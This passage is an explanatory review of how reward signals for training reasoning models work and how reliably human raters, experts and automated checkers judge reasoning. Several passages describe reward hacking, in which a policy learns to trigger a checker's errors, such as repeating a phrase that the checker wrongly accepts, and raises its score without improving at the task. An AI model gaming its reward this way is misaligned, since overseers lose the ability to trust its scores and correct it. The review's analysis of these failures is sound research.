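# Human feedback and automated verifiers as reward signals for reasoning: how reliable is each?

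## What are the reward signals, and what makes one reliable?

A large language model first learns by predicting an enormous amount of existing text. Developers then usually improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes outputs, a human or automated judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the skill that current models have at mathematics, programming and other long chains of reasoning comes from this later stage.

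The two main reward signals are human feedback and automated verifiers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores outputs with a model trained on human judgments to predict which outputs people will prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automated check, such as comparing the final answer with an answer key. Both signals are sometimes wrong, and a wrong score changes the model as much as a correct one.

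### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and the reward signal is the score it is trained to increase. On reasoning tasks, the policy writes step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of training with imperfect judges, breaks one round of training into four steps. The policy produces a group of outputs to the same prompt; the judge scores each one; a formula compares each score with the rest of the group; and an update makes the better-than-average outputs more likely and the others less likely.

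A widely used version of the formula comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If the G outputs in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of output i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The older standard method trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's own average instead, which saves a great deal of memory.

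Suppose the policy answers a question 16 times, and a checker gives two of the outputs a reward of 1 and the other fourteen a reward of 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each accepted output has an advantage of 2.65 and each rejected one −0.38, which means a rare success is strongly reinforced. If all 16 outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. This is why, as Rad and colleagues point out, this kind of training cannot get started on a problem the policy never solves. Because only differences within the group matter, a judge that scores every output too high by the same amount does no damage, but one that scores a bad output above a good one does.

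*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model, describes a run of 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 outputs per question, for a total of about 5.3 million outputs. Nobody can read that many, so even "human feedback" normally reaches the policy through a machine.

### The judges

The machine in RLHF is a preference reward model. People find it easier to pick the better of two outputs than to put a number on one, so developers collect comparisons and fit a model to them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the one they preferred, typically within three to five seconds. The reward model then learned a score r̂ for each clip such that

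P(people prefer 1 to 2) = exp(r̂₁) / (exp(r̂₁) + exp(r̂₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and it works like the Elo ratings of chess players, because the gap between two scores predicts how likely each side is to win. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scored clip, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. With language models, raters compare texts instead of clips. The model learns to predict the raters' approval, and nothing in the formula refers to truth.

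A verifier is any automated check used as a reward, and an outcome verifier checks the end result. An answer checker extracts the final answer from the text, often from a box where the policy must put it, and compares it with a reference. For code, the verifier runs the program against tests. For formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean tests whether each inference follows, so the result it checks is the reasoning itself. The reward is usually 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a very simple error in which a checker that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, even though they are the same number.

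A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer, so a long solution with one bad line need not lose credit for the good lines before it. *DeepSeekMath* tried this alongside ordinary outcome rewards, on the grounds that one score at the end may be too little guidance for a complex problem. It scored each step and gave each word credit for the scores from that point onwards, which is one of several ways to combine them. The drawback is that the scorer is also a trained model and needs labels, which in *DeepSeekMath* came from checks of answers.

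A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It may compare the output with a reference answer or use a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria that it marks one at a time. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no single right answer, but make the reward depend heavily on the quality of the model that applies them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed, changed only the judge, and found that the trained policies were meaningfully different.

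### Reliable at what?

We need to decide what a judge should detect before we can measure how often it is right. The least demanding target is a correct answer. A stricter one is valid steps, where each line follows from what came before and the lines together support the answer. Whether the model actually used the written steps to reach its answer is a separate question.

In practice, a model can reach a right answer through flawed steps if two mistakes cancel. A model that has memorised an answer can also write a valid derivation that played no part in producing it. Gupta and Joshi therefore define an error relative to the designer's target. If the designer wants valid reasoning, any judge that accepts a right answer resting on flawed steps has made a mistake. A right answer of this kind can be called a "flawed positive".

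With a target in place, there are two ways to be wrong. A false positive is a wrong output that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. A false negative is a right output that the judge rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs it rejects. One number combines them:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Statisticians know J as Youden's index. A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge with J = 0 accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so its verdict carries no information, and one with negative J accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones. J is more informative than plain accuracy. If 90% of a policy's outputs are right, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its false-positive rate is 100% and its J is zero. In theory, the sign of J also determines whether training makes the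 policy better or worse.

J doesn't show whether a policy can learn to trigger a checker's errors. Suppose a checker accepts one wrong output in a hundred. If these errors are random, the policy can't learn to produce them, but if they all come from outputs that contain a particular phrase, the policy can learn to write the phrase every time, and the false-positive rate climbs from 1% towards 100% during training. A false positive that the policy can learn to trigger is an exploitable error, and raising the reward in this way without doing the intended task any better is reward hacking. An error rate measured before training therefore only partly shows how reliable a judge is.

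### One problem, four outputs

A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h. What is its average speed for the whole trip? Suppose the policy writes four outputs to this problem.

- Output A works out that the first leg takes 2 hours and the second takes 1 hour, divides 120 km by 3 hours, and answers 40 km/h. This is right and sound.
- Output B has the first leg taking 1 hour and the second taking 2 hours. Both times are wrong, but they still add up to 3 hours, and the answer is again 40 km/h.
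- Output C reasons that the two legs are equally long, so the average speed must lie halfway between 30 and 60, and answers 45 km/h. This is wrong but plausible, and many people make the same mistake.
- Output D adds the two speeds and answers 90 km/h, faster than the car ever went.

The table gives the reward for each output, with the GRPO advantage in brackets. The middle column assumes a process reward model that makes no errors and rewards an output only when every step is valid. The last column uses invented scores for a preference reward model whose raters read quickly and did not work the problem themselves.

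| Output | Answer checker | Error-free process reward model | Preference reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and sound | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.73) | 3 (+1.07) |
| B: right but unsound | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (0.00) |
| C: wrong but plausible | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 2 (+0.53) |
| D: plainly wrong | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | −2 (−1.60) |

The answer checker pushes the policy equally towards A and B. If the target is right answers, its verdicts are all correct and J = 1. If the target is valid steps, the same verdicts include one error, because the checker accepts one of the three outputs without valid steps, and J falls to 0.67.

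The hurried raters reverse the order of B and C. B contains a visible blunder, since 60 km at 30 km/h takes two hours, not one, while they might make C's mistake themselves. With scores of 2 for C and 1 for B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives C a 73% chance of beating B. Training then makes a wrong answer more likely. If an output counts as accepted when its advantage is positive, these raters accept one of the two wrong answers and one of the two right ones, so J = 0. More careful raters would give different scores, and finding out how careful real raters are requires data.

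A model judge could reproduce any of these columns. If it is given only the answer key, it should match the answer checker. If it is told to test every step and is able to do so, it should match the middle column. Without a key, it might wrongly accept C.

None of these judges can determine whether A is the reasoning the policy used. If the policy had memorized this problem's answer, "40", from its training data, it could still write A word for word, and every column would stay the same.

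### From comparisons to verifiable rewards, and back to a mixture

Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons because people can recognise a good backflip without being able to write a formula for it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to backflip. Developers later used RLHF to train chat models such as ChatGPT, where "helpful" is just as hard to define.

*Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, traces the idea of rewarding language models for right answers back to work from 2022 such as STaR, the "self-taught reasoner". Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, which describes a set of openly documented models. Their method kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a reward of 10 for a verifiably correct output and 0 for anything else. They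 applied it after a round of preference tuning, using about 30,000 prompts that covered school and competition mathematics and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The gains were modest, with the smallest model improving from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school word problems. Adding a preference reward model's score to the check's made the results noisier, so the team left it out.

Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". They changed the name because a test can confirm that a program works even when there is no single correct program to compare it with.

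Lambert credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to use this type of training successfully. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned from only two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for formatting the reasoning and answer correctly. R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use trained reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored answers or steps, because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training and because retraining them was expensive.

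The finished R1 did use preference rewards for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, since longer exposure risked reward hacking. Such mixtures are now normal, and Lambert notes that reasoning models still rely on a large amount of RLHF. The signals also combine within a single task. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) had language models write a long reasoning trace, then scored the response with a preference reward model. This beat ordinary RLHF by 3 to 7 points on chat benchmarks.

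In 2026, reward signals usually come from a programmed check where one exists and a model judge elsewhere. *Thomson* (2026), which covers a model for drafting and transactional work among other things, follows that rule. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how digital environments will respond to an agent. It weights a rubric judge nine to one over a programmed check, which is included to guard against reward hacking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and tests for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it drops the separate preference reward model and has the policy itself grade outputs against a rubric. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's grading along with its answers, so the judge's error rates can shift with every update.

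## Can ordinary readers tell whether reasoning supports its conclusion?

The raters behind human feedback are often paid contractors without special knowledge of the subject. How reliable their judgment is depends on what they are asked to judge. On hard science problems, non-experts did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and reading the model's reasoning seems to have helped a little. When asked whether the steps were valid, they noticed most contradictions but missed most gaps. They performed close to chance when asked which steps the model had relied on. The main exception is a study with law-school admission questions, where short explanations helped readers a great deal.

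Most of these researchers were studying whether people trust AI assistants too much, and none trained a model on the readers' verdicts. But the readers did much the same job as raters, so we can often score them like any other judge, by their false positives, false negatives and J.

### Is the answer right?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems that the graduates could follow but mostly couldn't solve. The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people saw different material alongside the problem: the answer alone, the full reasoning trace, a short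 summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments both for and against it.

In the table, J works out as the gap between the two acceptance rates.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.06 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.15 |
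| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.21 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.21 |

(The paper's tables don't quite match, so the accuracy figures differ by up to about a point from what the acceptance rates imply.) The first group had almost no information to judge from, so its J was only 0.06. A J of 0.21 is better but still poor. Readers with the full trace approved more than half of the wrong answers.

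In Palod and colleagues' study, showing readers the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. This doesn't fit their description of traces as "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. They also write that traces increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but that share was 47.3% with the answer alone and 41.9% with the trace. The one-sided argument fits their description better because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though it also raised acceptance of right answers by more.

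Their case for two-sided arguments is stronger, but they overstate it. They describe this as the only format that led readers to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-alone group did, but the summary did the same by a smaller margin. Two-sided arguments tie with the full trace on accuracy and J. Readers who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more right ones than readers of the full trace, which is better for anyone who minds false positives more than false negatives.

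These results come from few people, with each group making about 100 judgments on right answers and 100 on wrong ones. At that size, two acceptance rates need to differ by 13 or 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Even that threshold is probably too low, because it treats one person's eight judgments as independent. The seven-point advantage of two-sided arguments on wrong answers could easily be due to chance. Only the gains on right answers from the full trace and the one-sided argument reach the threshold, and they barely do. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons. The study gives some reason to think that reading a case for an answer makes people accept more right answers, but it is too small to rank the formats.

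Readers' ratings of the traces are also relevant to preference rewards. After each judgment, readers said whether the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Readers were therefore much more likely to accept an answer when they felt the trace had helped them understand it, but less likely to judge it correctly. Some readers may have called the trace helpful because they had just accepted its answer.

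Other studies found the indiscriminate effect that Palod and colleagues expected, or something close to it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. When the model was wrong, participants who saw an explanation answered correctly only 17.2% of the time, less often than those who saw none. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 people how likely it was that a model's answer was correct, given its explanation. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, these readers gave the right one the higher probability about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which readers couldn't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models were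 older (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), but the comparison shows that their probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, and that the text didn't convey it to readers.

### Are the steps valid?

Readers can notice a bad step even when they are wrong about the answer, so their ability to spot bad steps needs a separate test. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested it with reasoning about everyday moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short description. A model first wrote a clean chain of reasoning, and people checked it. For most scenarios, the researchers then removed a step that the conclusion needed (an omission), reversed a claim to make the chain inconsistent (a contradiction), or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text (a hallucination). Each of 800 online workers read one chain and said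 whether it contained a factual or logical error.

| Planted error | Readers who reported an error | J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.24 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 0.51 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 0.54 |

(Here J is the detection rate minus the 15.5% false-alarm rate on clean chains.)

These results are considerably better than the science results, at least for errors that are visible on the page. Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to work out what is missing. Park and colleagues note that people routinely leave obvious premises unstated, so some readers who missed an omission may have filled in the premise themselves rather than been fooled. Even so, omissions were the most common error they found in the unedited reasoning of six models, which makes readers' difficulty with them especially damaging.

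The conclusion affected whether readers reported errors in the reasoning. Every scenario came in two versions, one ending in the verdict that the benchmark counts as right and one in the opposite verdict. With the right verdict, 4% of readers reported an error in a clean chain and 55% in a contradictory one. With the wrong verdict, the figures were 27% and 82%. The gap between clean and contradictory chains barely changed (51 points against 55), and the same was true for the other two types of error. So disagreeing with a conclusion made readers more likely to report an error, but no better at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning. Some of the 27% may have been right, since a reader could fairly say that the last step of a clean argument for a wrong verdict doesn't follow.

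Readers' trust followed the verdict even more closely. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust at 1.97 when clean reasoning ended in the wrong verdict and 3.10 when self-contradictory reasoning ended in the right one. Across all readers, agreement with the verdict and trust in the system correlated at 0.82. A reward built from ratings like these would favour flawed reasoning that reaches the correct answer over sound arguments for conclusions that the raters dislike.

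Tone mattered less. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of chains with hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones ("clearly", "without doubt"), while their trust hardly changed. These shares appear to include chains without errors, in which case part of the drop comes from fewer false alarms.

The setting limits how well these results generalize. Moral judgments have no proof to check, and the errors were artificial. Readers also knew to look for an error because the question asked about it, while a rater comparing two outputs may not be prompted to look for errors.

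### Did the model use the steps?

Testing whether readers can tell which steps a model relied on requires an independent way to identify those steps. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, did this by editing reasoning traces. They chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model rewrite the target with all randomness switched off. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced the target.

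They turned these results into 50 multiple-choice questions. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving grade-school arithmetic problems, so the mathematics was no obstacle. Readers saw the trace up to the target sentence and had to pick which one of four highlighted earlier sentences had influenced it. They also saw how the target sentence would have begun without the influential sentence. Eighty people with university degrees averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. Neither a science background nor experience with AI made a difference. Pooling opinions helped only somewhat. On the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same answer, that answer was right about 40% of the time.

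One of their examples shows why the task was hard for readers. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model must work out how far he runs in total. The target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. An earlier sentence had already restated that distance, and most people would pick it as the one that mattered, but the one that did was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to plan the calculation instead of restating the distance.

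The same example shows a limit of the test. Deleting the restated distance changed nothing because the model could still read it in the problem. Under this definition, any fact that appears twice counts as unused, even if the answer depends on it. A sentence can also change the wording of the next line without changing the result. So the 29% shows that readers can't predict how the text would have continued after an edit, not that they misjudge what the answer rests on. That is a narrower failure, but still a serious one for anyone who hopes to learn the model's process from its text. Readers did much better on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%, worse than guessing).

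A reasoning trace can be useful to a model and still mislead readers about what the model did. To explain how, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word to a whiteboard before each reset. That person would write whatever was useful for the next round. The notes would be essential to solving the problem, but they could leave out most of the calculation, and some might mean something different to their author than to a visitor. The analogy shows how a trace could mislead readers, but does not by itself prove that this happens.

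An easier test is whether reading a model's explanation helps people predict the model's next answers, as it should if the explanation reveals how the model works. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

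### Where explanations did help

The best evidence that ordinary readers can tell whether reasoning supports its conclusion comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty science and engineering students answered ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model got six right and four wrong. Twenty students saw only the model's answers, and another twenty also saw its explanations.

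| | Answer only | With the model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |

The students ended up more accurate than the model, which scored 60%. If the explanations had only persuaded them, the last row would have gone down. The students followed at most 52.5% of the model's wrong answers, so their J was at least 0.37, clearly above any value in the study by Palod and colleagues.

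One possible reason for the difference is that the LSAT readers had the evidence in front of them. An LSAT question contains a short argument, so readers can check a claim about it by rereading, whereas checking a step in a physics problem requires knowing the physics. A second task in the same paper, in which students had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes, gives some support for this. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not make them more accurate. In a version where 27 students saw the answer first and then an explanation, accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8% while confidence rose.

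The content of the explanations probably mattered too. For the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 was prompted to write one or two sentences on every answer choice, including how each related to the argument. A student who doubted the model's pick could read something about the alternatives, whereas a reasoning trace usually ends up supporting one answer. A verbal format wasn't enough on its own, because explanations that people had written for the same questions brought accuracy to only 55.5%. Cohen and colleagues caution that they can't say which difference between their tasks was responsible, because the tasks differed in several ways at once, including the model and the quality of the explanations.

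The size of the effect is also less certain than it looks. Everyone in the LSAT study saw the same ten questions, and the AI got only four of them wrong, so the evidence on catching AI errors comes from those four. Each group of 20 students had 80 chances to catch an error, and they caught 38 with explanations and 22 without. The paper also prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, which suggests a copying mistake in one of the two. The gain in accuracy is large enough that it is probably real for these questions, but we can't tell whether it would hold for four other errors.

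If material about the alternatives is what helped, two-sided arguments should help elsewhere too. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) provides a test in an area where ordinary people are the experts. The researchers chose the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions, and had GPT-4o argue for and against both. People then gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). A good judge should rate right answers well above wrong ones. The table shows the size of that gap, calculated from the mean ratings.

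| Arguments shown | Gap, questions about social situations | Gap, general common sense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| For | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Against | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| For and against | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument made readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two-sided arguments did this mainly by lowering the ratings of right answers, by 0.75 and 0.65 points, while the ratings of wrong answers hardly changed. Even arguments in favour of a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers grew suspicious when a model defended something obvious. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, which could account for some of the drop. But the change of raters can't explain why arguments for and against wrong answers moved their ratings in opposite directions.

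This fits the science study better than it first appears. Palod and colleagues asked readers before each problem whether they could solve it. Among those who said they couldn't, accuracy was 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 46.7% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 61.5% with two-sided arguments and 80.0% with the answer alone. The subgroups are small, especially the second, but both studies are consistent with the idea that hearing both sides moves accuracy towards the middle, which helps readers who have no idea and hurts those who already know the answer.

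### Do length and reading time matter?

Reasoning traces are long and raters have limited time, so it would be useful to know how the amount of text and the time spent on it affect their judgment. Two proper experiments have tested length. In the first, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 people explanations in three sizes: long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), and a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was (about 9 words). Readers' confidence in the answer rose with each increase in length, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not improve. When a right answer and a wrong one were paired at random, readers had given the right one the higher probability 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference that is probably noise.

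How an answer expressed uncertainty was more useful to readers than its length. People had less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers who made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again. In the second half of the task, participants had a relevant fact about each candidate that they knew the AI lacked. Their final decisions matched the AI's recommendation 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with one paragraph of reasoning and 81.7% with three. The extra deference reduced the benefit of having the additional fact, which improved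 accuracy by 18.2 points when participants saw no reasoning and by 15.0 points when they saw three paragraphs.

The two experiments had conflicting results on whether longer texts are more persuasive. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues' participants had formed their own opinions first. Neither experiment showed that extra length improved anyone's judgment.

Both studies used texts much shorter than the traces of current reasoning models, which can run to thousands of words. Palod and colleagues' comparison of full traces with summaries comes closest to a test at realistic length. Accuracy was 60.4% with full traces and 56.2% with summaries, a difference too small to separate the two with 25 people in each group. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that readers rated DeepSeek-R1's traces as harder to interpret than summaries of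 them, explanations written afterwards, or correct traces generated by an algorithm. Readers also found R1's traces the most demanding and frustrating.

The evidence on reading time is only correlational. Levy and colleagues' participants spent an average of 52 seconds per question, and those who took longer on a question were no more likely to get it right. Park and colleagues found that detection rates stayed about the same when they excluded the fastest responses. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), where people checked claims with various kinds of help, the correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.10. Among those who had only a model's explanation, it was −0.54, so slower readers tended to do worse.

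These correlations don't show whether more time would help, because people spend longer on questions they find hard. None of these studies assigned reading times at random, which would be needed to find out whether a non-expert would judge a long trace any better with an hour than with a minute.

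## How reliable are expert graders of long outputs?

Experts judge long reasoning much better than ordinary readers do, but the difference is hard to measure precisely. Researchers could usually check an ordinary reader's verdict against an answer key. A two-page proof has no key, so they can only check one expert's verdict against another's, by having two experts grade the same output and counting how often they agree.

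Expert graders agreed on about 90% of competition proofs, 56% of answers in research mathematics and 32% of first-year university proofs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the graders chose among two, four and six possible grades respectively. Two experts can also agree and both be wrong, if they miss the same flaw.

### Grading five thousand competition proofs

The 90% figure comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges graded 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They averaged about 430 judgments each over four weeks and found 43% of the proofs correct.

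A judge saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof without the model's name, then marked the proof correct or incorrect. The pass mark was equivalent to 5 out of 7 points in olympiad marking, so judges could forgive a slip that was easy to fix or a missing case that was easy to settle. They had to fail a proof that called a difficult step trivial, skipped heavy algebra, generalised from a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem that a quick search wouldn't find. They could also abstain, or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs.

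The flaws can be very small. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 had established that a quantity X is at least 3 − S/3, and that S is at least 3. It concluded that X is at least 2. But 3 − S/3 shrinks as S grows, so knowing that S is at least 3 only shows that this lower bound is 2 or less, and the conclusion doesn't follow. Readers also rarely get a warning, since only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem.

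Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and gave the same verdict 90.4% of the time (plus or minus 2.6 points). A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that a few came from unclear instructions, but in most cases one judge had overlooked an error in the proof.

### From agreement to an error rate

Dekoninck and colleagues used the agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Call that probability p. Because there are only two possible verdicts, two judges agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are wrong, which has probability p². So

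0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

and solving for p gives about 5%. The margin of error on the agreement rate alone allows anything from 3.6% to 6.5%.

The calculation assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely because subtle flaws are hard for everyone to see and both judges worked from the same official solution. Suppose that 5% of the proofs contain a flaw that no judge would notice. Both judges would wrongly accept these proofs, and so would agree on them. For overall agreement to be 90.4%, each judge must also be wrong on about another 5% of proofs, which makes the true error rate about 10%. Double grading can't distinguish this case from one where the mistakes are independent and the original estimate is right.

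More generally, if the two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). With the observed 9.6% disagreement, a correlation of 0.3 implies an error rate of 7.4%, and a correlation of 0.5 implies 10.8%. The 5% estimate is therefore better read as a lower bound, apart from sampling error. However, the team did some of the double grading in a pilot phase, before refining its instructions, so agreement may have been higher, and the error rate lower, in later grading.

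Adding a third grader also helps less when graders miss the same flaws. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a set of expert-graded university-level proofs, gave each problem to two experts where possible and had a third settle disagreements. If each expert independently makes errors 5% of the time, this procedure is wrong on only 0.7% of proofs. If another 5% of proofs have flaws that all three experts would miss, it is wrong on nearly 6%, because the first two agree on those proofs and the third is never consulted.

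A single error rate also doesn't separate false positives, where a judge overlooks a flaw, from false negatives. If every mistake in the corpus were a false positive, and the judges' mistakes were independent, each judge would accept about 9% of the incorrect proofs and J would be about 0.91. Even with an error rate of 10% in both directions, J would be 0.8, compared with 0.21 for the non-experts who read full traces of science problems.

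### Research mathematics

Agreement was much lower in *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), whose problems range from difficult graduate exam questions to open research questions. The mathematician who wrote a problem normally grades the models' answers to it, from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution. To test this grading, several people independently graded answers to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The scores were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%.

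Some of that agreement is luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would match if each handed out their usual mix of scores at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Schmitt and colleagues report a kappa of 0.40, which implies chance agreement of about 27%. On the competition proofs, judges who accept 43% of proofs at random would agree 51% of the time, so 90.4% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.80. Having four possible grades instead of two therefore does not fully explain the gap between the two projects. Kappa is strict for a four-point scale, though, because it treats a 2 against a 3 as no better than a 0 against a 3.

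Graders also answered eight yes-or-no questions about each answer. The table leaves out pairs in which either grader chose "not sure" or "not applicable".

| Question about the model's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Did it understand the problem? | 81.5% |
| Is it useful? | 75.9% |
| Does it cite invented facts? | 74.4% |
| Does it contain a conceptual error? | 74.0% |
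| Does it contain a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Does it show mathematical insight? | 68.9% |
| Is the logic incorrect? | 66.7% |

Experts nearly always agreed on whether the answer was right, but much less often on whether the steps were valid. If two graders say "yes" equally often, they will agree on a yes-or-no question at least half the time by chance, so 66.7% agreement on validity means a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of at most 0.33. A reward for valid reasoning in research mathematics would therefore depend heavily on which expert gave it.

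Schmitt and colleagues found that the second grader sometimes failed a correct solution because they didn't know that a result the model cited exists and applies. Such false negatives are the opposite of the typical mistake on competition proofs. Schmitt and colleagues expect a problem's own author to make fewer of them, in which case their normal grading is more reliable than the 56.2% suggests. But trusting citations is also risky, because the models' mistakes were often a single false claim in an otherwise sound argument, sometimes introduced as a "well-known result". A grader who doesn't know the literature must look up every such claim or guess. All of these percentages are rough because there were only 18 questions.

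### How serious is the mistake?

*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) found that experts agreed less on easy proofs, which suggests that difficult mathematics is not the main cause of disagreement. The study used 65 solutions to exercises from the first weeks of a mathematics degree at Imperial College London. Experienced students wrote the solutions and planted typical mistakes in some. One marker graded all 65 from 0 to 5, and two others graded half each. The two sets of grades matched exactly for 32.3% of solutions and were within one point for 72.3%.

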